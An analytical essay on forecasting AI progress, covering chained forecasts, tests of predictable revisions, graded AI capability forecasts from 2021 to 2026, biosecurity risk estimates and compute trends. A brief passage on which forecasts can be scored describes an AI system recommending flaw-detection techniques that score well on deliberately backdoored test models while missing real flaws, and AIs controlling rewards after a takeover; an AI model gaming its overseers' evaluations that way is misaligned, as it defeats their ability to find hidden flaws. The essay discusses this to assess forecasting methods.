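Neither the Brier score nor the log score is safer in general for forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%, no news arrives, and the model's preference for high numbers adds about a quarter of a percentage point at the first link under either rule. After three links the forecast is 1.7% with the Brier score and 1.9% with the log score, but after twelve it is about 4% with the Brier score and 12% with the log score. If the preference were for low numbers instead, the fixed steps under the Brier score would take the forecast to zero after about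 four links, while the log score would still leave it at about 0.1% after twelve.

### Evidence from other chained predictions

Statisticians have long compared two ways of forecasting a series of numbers several steps ahead. *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting* (Ben Taieb and Atiya, 2016) describes a recursive method, which fits one model to predict the next step, then feeds its forecasts back in as inputs. A direct method fits a separate model for each number of steps ahead.

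For example, suppose training compute grows fivefold a year but a one-year model puts the growth at 5.5-fold. Applying the model repeatedly gives a forecast that is 33% too high after three years and 61% after five. A direct five-year model avoids this, but ten years of data contain only two separate five-year periods to learn from. Ben Taieb and Atiya describe the same trade-off. If a model has the wrong form, its bias grows the further ahead it forecasts, while direct forecasts can vary more because they use less data. They recommend a compromise in which the model forecasts part of the period at a time.

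*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) reports a similar result for neural networks, which forecast best when trained on neither a single step nor the full distance of the forecast. So the monthly links in Arun's example may not be the best length, and only experiments could find the best one.

Forecasters can also correct a recursive forecast after making it. In *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012) start with recursive forecasts, which they treat as biased, and adjust them to remove the bias. On simulated data and real series from two forecasting competitions, this did at least about as well as the better of the two basic methods. People who use AI forecasts could make a similar adjustment, but they would need a record of how accurate past forecasts made that far ahead had been.

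However, recursive forecasts are not always more biased than direct ones. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) shows that with linear models, neither method is inherently more biased. With nonlinear models, either can be more biased, because applying a model repeatedly lets it represent patterns that a single direct model of the same form cannot. In a two-step test on real data with small neural networks, the recursive method had a lower average error, but its results varied more from run to run.

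Errors can grow much faster in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, found that a program that makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. One mistake can take the program into situations the expert never met, where it has not learned what to do. For example, a program that has only watched good drivers may never have seen how to get back onto the road after leaving it.

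*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for one such case, a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. With an error rate of 1%, the program makes about 0.5 mistakes on average in ten steps when it relies on its own earlier predictions, compared with 0.1 when someone supplies the correct earlier items. Over 50 steps, the averages are more than nine and 0.5, respectively.

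Their remedy is to let the program act, have the expert show what to do in the situations the program reaches, and retrain it on those examples. Total error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided a single mistake does limited damage later.

Arun's method has a similar advantage. In September, Requiem uses the real September polls, so it does not have to rely on what it predicted in August. Someone who writes a ten-year AI scenario in one sitting cannot make this correction. Their account of 2031 depends on an imagined 2030, where their usual methods may no longer work. Returning to the scenario every year and replacing the imagined events with measurements would limit the error carried into later years.

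### Testing whether revisions are predictable

Forecasters can look for bias before the outcome is known. If a forecast equals the expected value of the next one, the average revision should be zero given everything the forecaster knew. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

A forecast can still be more likely to fall than to rise. Suppose a capability that has not yet arrived has a 5% chance of arriving each month. The chance that it arrives within a year is 46%. After a month without it, the forecast for the same deadline should fall to 43%. The forecast has a 95% chance of this small fall and a 5% chance of jumping to 100%, so its expected value stays at 46%. Someone who follows only the questions that are still open will see the forecasts drift steadily down, even though nobody has made a mistake.

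Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the martingale property to test whether a forecaster updates rationally. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability π, and uncertainty by π(1 − π). For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, the chance of two heads before two coin tosses is 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16, and it falls to 0 once both results are known. Heads and then tails takes the forecast from 25% to 50% to 0%, a movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the movement is only 1/16. The average across all four possible results is 3/16.

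They applied the test to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. After they removed very rapid changes, prices on a large sports betting market came close to passing the test. However, the test measures whether forecasts tend to return towards 50%, so it cannot detect a mistaken revision that starts from exactly 50%.

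In an essay separate from his six-premise estimate, Carlsmith applies the idea of predictable revisions to people who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. Their reaction makes sense only if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon, since otherwise they should have been worried already.

Date forecasts are harder to test than probability forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster in some situation, so revisions alone, such as those the AI Futures Project has made to its timelines, cannot show bias. A test also requires the forecaster to state a range. If someone gives an expected arrival date with a standard deviation of four years, the variance is 16, and the squared revisions should add up to 16 on average by the time the answer is known. Four revisions of two years would fit. Ten revisions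 of three years would add up to 90, which suggests the original range was much too narrow.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) also tested language models for predictable revisions, by comparing their opinions before and after steps of written reasoning. A separate model judged how confident each passage was. In 51 of 54 set-ups, the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The effect was smallest on forecasting questions, where a model that started at 80% rose by about one percentage point more per step than one that started at 50%. Set-ups with more predictable revisions had worse Brier scores.

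A change of one point per step is easily large enough that it could cause trouble over a long chain. But these changes occurred within a single answer, not between forecasts made a month apart, and the models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the results was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Which AI forecasts meet the conditions

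The limit on bias is useful only if someone eventually observes the outcome. If nobody compared the October forecast with the election result, Requiem could give any number, as long as it gave the same one every month.

Some AI forecasts meet this condition, such as forecasts of whether a model will reach a given score on a named benchmark by the end of the year. Forecasts of time horizons meet it less well, because the measurements can be very uncertain, as METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 was. A measurement error enters the chain only once, at the end, but it can be far larger than the bias in any link. Comparing one forecast with the next will not reveal it. Whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own is even harder to settle, because people may disagree about what counts as proof.

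The outcome must also be safe from tampering. In Arun's example, developers ask an AI which technique for finding hidden flaws in models will work best, and they judge the techniques on models they have deliberately given such flaws. The AI has a reason to recommend whichever technique will do well on those models, even if it would miss real flaws. Forecasts of an AI takeover fail this condition completely, since the AIs that took over could control the rewards. Arun suggests forecasting earlier warning signs instead, such as safeguards starting to fail, as long as they would appear well before a takeover.

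A check at each link is the easiest condition to meet. Every six months, a forecasting group could ask its members what they expect to forecast six months later, and then compare those answers with the forecasts they actually give. Published AI timelines usually give only a date for each milestone, which leaves nothing to check before that date. An AI system that makes forecasts would also have to believe that its developers will make the comparisons and give the rewards, so the developers would need a record of keeping such promises.

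The hardest condition for AI forecasts to meet is that they must not change the outcome. Arun describes several AI companies that ask a model whether their competitors will remain cautious. The model predicts that they will speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true because they believed it. A government might instead respond to a forecast of dangerous AI in 2028 by slowing development, in which case the danger may come later and the forecast will look wrong. Forecasters could estimate what would happen if nobody acted on the forecast, but nobody can check that estimate once somebody has acted.

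Forecasts of benchmark scores over the next few months therefore come closest to meeting all the conditions, especially if few people act on the forecasts. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities several years away, which matter most for safety plans, are the least likely to meet the conditions.

Arun argues for recursive forecasting without experimental evidence, and nobody appears to have published a test since. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports the nearest experiment, but it uses a different method, which trains a language model on forecasting questions and rewards it with the log score once the real outcomes are known. Researchers could test Arun's idea directly using questions whose answers are known but came too late to be in the model's training data. They could train one copy of the model on a chain of monthly forecasts and another on immediate grades, then compare their Brier scores three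 months ahead.

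## Scored forecasts of AI capability, 2021 to 2026

Nearly all the AI forecasts scored so far concern regularly published figures, such as company revenue or results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Most were made no more than about three years ahead. They test the early steps in the chain from chips to dangerous capabilities much better than the later ones.

### The first contests

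In August 2021 an AI research group offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for accurate forecasts of four benchmarks. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The combined forecast for 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions.

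Video action recognition also improved somewhat faster than the forecasters expected. But progress was slower than they forecast on the only one of the four benchmarks that measured robustness, which tested how well image classifiers handle pictures deliberately altered to fool them.

The size of the MATH miss is partly due to luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the 2022 score would have stayed near 7% and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. Comparing dates is less sensitive to the exact day of release. The forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% only by 2025, which was about three years too late.

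Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the forecasting team Samotsvety used a tool without the limit, and 50.3% was still around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Hypermind's forecasters did better on mathematics the next year, when the MATH score for June 2023 fell inside their range, but the MMLU score was again far outside it.

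The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and others superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their strong records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

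| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. It is much more likely that the forecasters underestimated how fast language models in general would improve and this one mistake affected all four answers, so the four misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

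The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. They did not underestimate every technology, so a planner could not have corrected all their forecasts by making every date earlier.

Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities and about rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule either.

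### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, AI had been surprising forecasters for several years. Epoch AI reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Many were early-career AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The results on five benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
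|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. But OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, which made the question easier for forecasters who knew about it.

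The biggest miss was on Cybench, where the score rose by 47 points instead of the expected 27. Epoch AI guesses from the written explanations that some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend, and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters overestimated the gain, expecting 16 points when the score rose by 9. They had argued that companies train their models specifically for this benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they are past the halfway mark. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and does not know why the score stayed so low.

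Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose, which gives these forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

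Forecasters did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December 2024 the total was around $6.4 billion, so the starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36. The forecast also implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, which is another factor of 1.4. Multiplied together, the two factors account for the whole error of 1.9. About half of the error therefore came from the outdated starting figure, and a current one would have removed it.

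The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### Expert panels and the open problems of mathematics

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP, a panel that tracks the beliefs of computer scientists, economists and other experts through monthly surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

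In late 2025, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of the forecast. A reader of the report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The jump from 7% to 33% on such a small test exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved.

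The panel also underestimated time horizons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The best model managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run pace but is slower than the recent one.

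The largest forecasting error concerns famous open problems in mathematics. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In December 2024 the same survey went to more than 1,000 researchers, and the median date was about 2054. The organisers describe the rounds as very similar in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so a year of progress had apparently not brought the expected date any closer.

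Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Only 21 months earlier, researchers' median forecast was that this would take about 30 years. Formal validation of the result could take several years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

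Other groups came closer than the researchers, but not very close. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI to solve one independently. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave AI a median 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The LEAP forecast is not wrong in the way that a flat denial would be, because an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten. But the median does not show how widely the experts disagreed. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter at most 10%.

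The experts' written reasons explain some of that gap. Those who gave high numbers cited AI's olympiad results and a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that its researchers were close to solving one of the Millennium problems. Those who gave low numbers argued that olympiad questions can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while the Millennium problems need new concepts, and that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Some relied on the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. A forecaster who relied on those rules could be right under a strict reading of the question and still have misjudged what AI would be able to do.

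Todd compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He also grades his own forecasts. Three of the results fell within his ranges, and the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, came much sooner than he expected. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

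He traces his errors partly to early 2025, when progress had recently sped up and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then followed the new one. He also misread percentages by expecting scores to rise by a fixed number of points. If scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so adding two points each time gives a forecast that is far too low.

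Todd's ranking covers a single period in which progress accelerated, and every group faced the same surprise. People who always expect fast progress would rank well in such a period regardless of skill. But in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than the rest, although the difference was too small to mean much.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

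AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then surpassing people at everything during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) check the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and express each result as a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65%, and they raised this to about 75% after looking at data up to July.

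In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, while its revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario.

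Some of the grades depend on which version of a forecast is scored. The scenario's graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the group's model should have produced. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo get 65% by weighting each category of prediction equally, whereas the plain average of all the individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%.

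At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take 49 months and happen in mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen in late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect them somewhat later than mid-2029, because they think growth in computing power and in the number of researchers will slow.

AI 2027 describes the course of events its creators thought most likely. Their most likely dates were earlier than their median dates, so one would expect events to happen somewhat later than in the scenario even if they had no bias about AI.

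Company leaders have made bolder claims with less explanation. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that uses two AI models to check its verdicts, lists 11 prominent predictions. It has graded five of them, four as failures. The failures include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only success was the prediction that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025, which Yudkowsky had backed in a bet.

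Scoring a forecast as "missed" leaves out how far off it was. Todd thinks most company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The verdict on Altman's claim also depends on what counts as joining the workforce. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, agents for everyday errands struggled to find users in 2025, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning over $500 million a year by September.

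The oldest failure on the list is much larger. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. The site lists the prediction as wrong because the workforce grew. This growth is stronger evidence against Hinton's advice than against his view of the technology, since software can get very good at reading scans without replacing radiologists. If medical schools had followed the advice, they would have made the shortage worse and could not have reversed it quickly.

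### How a late date becomes a low risk

A forecaster who expects a capability to arrive later than it does will also underestimate any risk that depends on it. The clearest example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, to estimate the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had passed some test of ability by early 2026.

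The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failed laboratory experiments. Several other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test and beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their fields. The institute thinks AI had probably also passed another of the tests, which involves long written questions about making biological weapons.

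A forecaster who held exactly these median views would have to satisfy a simple equation:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the chance that AI matches the virologists in time, and r is the risk if it does not. Since r cannot be negative, p is at most 20%. If r is 0.2%, p is about 8%. When the forecaster learns that the capability has arrived, p becomes 100% and the overall risk rises fivefold to 1.5%, even though the forecaster has not changed any opinion about viruses, laboratories or terrorists. This is only an illustration, because each median may come from a different person.

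The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the extra risk. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. By these figures, each year that non-experts had this ability without these measures in place would add 0.85 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic. Someone who expected the ability in 2032 would see little reason to pass a screening law in 2026.

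Later evidence casts doubt on the 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had matched the virologists on the test. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. They may have expected good safeguards, doubted that test scores indicate much about real danger, or failed to take o3's result into account.

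These forecasters erred in the other direction when they predicted how much AI would help beginners. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete all three tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four people. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a modest benefit, but the forecast for the language-model group was clearly too high, since a true rate of 27% would have meant about 20 successes.

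The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. On the 2022 tournament's AI questions, by contrast, the experts had done better than the superforecasters. Knowing a subject well does not seem to consistently reduce forecasting errors. However, the groups were small, and most of the differences between them could be due to chance.

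When they learned the results, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a 2026 repeat of the trial found that language models made success five times as likely, and the median was 0.7%, roughly double. Measured in orders of magnitude, about half of an error in the capability forecast carries over into this risk estimate. The experts' risk estimate rose fivefold once AI passed the Virology Capabilities Test, so an error about when that would happen had a much larger effect.

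### Where scoring stops

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. The most and least accurate forecasters held much the same range of views about the long run, so the results don't support planners relying on the best scorers' views of those risks.

Even a benchmark score can be hard to compare with an earlier one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems were corrected in June 2026. AI's score of 40% at the end of 2025 and the 94% that Todd reports for September 2026 are therefore not from quite the same test. Benchmarks also differ from the abilities they are meant to measure. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of seven tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.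 A score above the human baseline on RE-Bench therefore does not mean that AI can run a laboratory.

The choice of questions also affects the record. The AI Digest built its survey around the idea that automated research will lead to a surge in AI capabilities, and AI Forecast Ledger deliberately picks the loudest claims. A record of sober forecasts by the same company leaders might look quite different. In surveys, as Sarma and colleagues note, researchers give substantially different dates for human-level AI when the question is framed differently, so some of the apparent error may come from how the organisers asked.

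Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that a good record of forecasting AI capabilities is little evidence of skill at forecasting politics. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots, reasoning models and AI assistants. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, and neither happened to the extent it described. AI 2027 predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. Nardo expects forecasts to get less precise as politics matters more, because forecasters have no trend line for how governments will respond.

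Forecasters also learn, so the size of their past errors is a poor guide to the size of their next ones. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025. Among people who answered LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Yet in spring 2026, among experts who expected artificial general intelligence this century, the median forecast was still 2050. A planner who moved every forecast forward by the error of 2022 would overcorrect the forecasts of some people who have already adjusted.

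AI is also getting better at forecasting. In October 2025, Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026, AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) finds language models close to the best human forecasters, having doubted a year earlier that they were suited to the task.

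That skill may not extend to conditional forecasts, which planners need most. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among those on which nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters do. Human forecasters have little record on them either, because the condition usually isn't met and the forecast can't be scored. The condition in the biosecurity study was met, but the risks are so small that outcomes will do little to show which forecasts were right. The chance of no epidemic in ten years is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%.

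## Measured trends in compute, algorithms and task length

In the 2022 tournament, neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat a rule that extended the current trend. Planners who rely on such a rule need to know the trend. The trend in training compute is the easiest to measure, at least when companies publish their figures. Researchers have to infer algorithmic progress from a few dozen models, and their estimates of the length of task a model can handle depend heavily on which tasks they choose.

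### Training compute

Estimates of how fast training compute grows have changed several times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) cites a finding that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) uses a 2022 estimate that compute for large training runs doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives the current figure as fivefold a year, or a doubling about every five months. Over four years, these rates would multiply compute by roughly 18,000, 40 and 625, respectively.

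Each rate may be right for its own period, since the estimates cover different years and different sets of models. But if the nine-month figure is right for later years, extending the 2018 rate for four more years would have produced a forecast more than 400 times too high.

Training compute has become harder to observe. Companies no longer publish it for most leading models, so Pimpale and colleagues did not use it to forecast new ones. It also accounts for less of a model's capability. Since 2024 developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. They also let models reason at length before answering, which uses compute each time the model runs. Epoch AI finds too little public data on the compute used after pre-training, the first stage of training, to work out how fast it is growing.

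Moving compute into reinforcement learning can speed up progress for a while, even if total training compute grows no faster. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training compute and the company raises that share tenfold each year. The share reaches 100% after two years, and compute for reinforcement learning can then grow only as fast as the total. Progress measured during those two years would show a pace that could not last. Without public figures for the share, outsiders cannot tell how close a company is to this limit.

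Using more compute to run a model can also improve its answers, so two models with the same training compute may differ a lot in what they can do. This weakens any forecast or law based on training compute alone.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers mostly estimate algorithmic progress in one of two ways. The first is to pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measure how fast the compute falls over time. MIRI did this at 12 levels for models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The second is to write an equation that links capability to compute and release date, and fit it to all the models at once.

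The table gives the yearly fall in compute, as estimated by several methods. Ho and colleagues published the first estimate in 2024. The next three come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the last two come from MIRI.

| Method | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Equation, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Equation fitted to capability scores | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
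| Ordinary least-squares regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of similar models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Trends at 12 capability levels, median | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| The same trends, weighted mean | 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 |

The first three ranges are mostly 95% confidence intervals, and the others show the lowest and highest single results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its direct comparisons as quite unreliable.

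Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The threefold estimate excludes everything after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some benchmarks. Spread over two years, a one-off gain of that size would raise the annual rate from threefold to 9.5-fold. The rate would then fall back unless developers found another such gain.

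The highest estimates, which are MIRI's, also measure something different from the lowest because they are for catching up with an existing model. Later developers know that the goal is reachable, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute.

To predict when a new capability will first appear, a forecaster needs to know how much compute it would have taken with older methods. Nobody can observe that directly, because nobody carried out the enormous training run required. The 60-fold figure is therefore more useful for estimating how soon smaller groups could copy a dangerous model than for predicting when the first one will arrive.

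Small samples make the averages unstable. At one of MIRI's 12 levels, the compute fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out that level and keeping MIRI's other weights reduces the mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Comparing only two models can give an even more extreme rate. GPT-5 performed similarly to Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier and used around five times the compute, and a fivefold fall every month would compound to a 244-million-fold fall every year.

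A reader of MIRI's article suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the result because they used a lot of compute for their ability. Without them the mean was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that should not matter. The reader also pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

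The reader and MIRI's author nevertheless had similar expectations. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The reader predicted that a year later a model could match its score with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 times less, and gave an 80% chance that the reduction would be between fourfold and 63-fold. MIRI's author also considered a 13-fold reduction quite likely.

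One of the equations is based on the clearly false assumption that all companies have equally good algorithms and data at any given date. According to Epoch AI, a critic of the growth-rate estimate argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* treats the agreement among three lower estimates as reassuring, but only two of them are measurements, and one is a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The three estimates imply that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight, six and seven and a half months, which is a 2.8-fold to fourfold fall each year.

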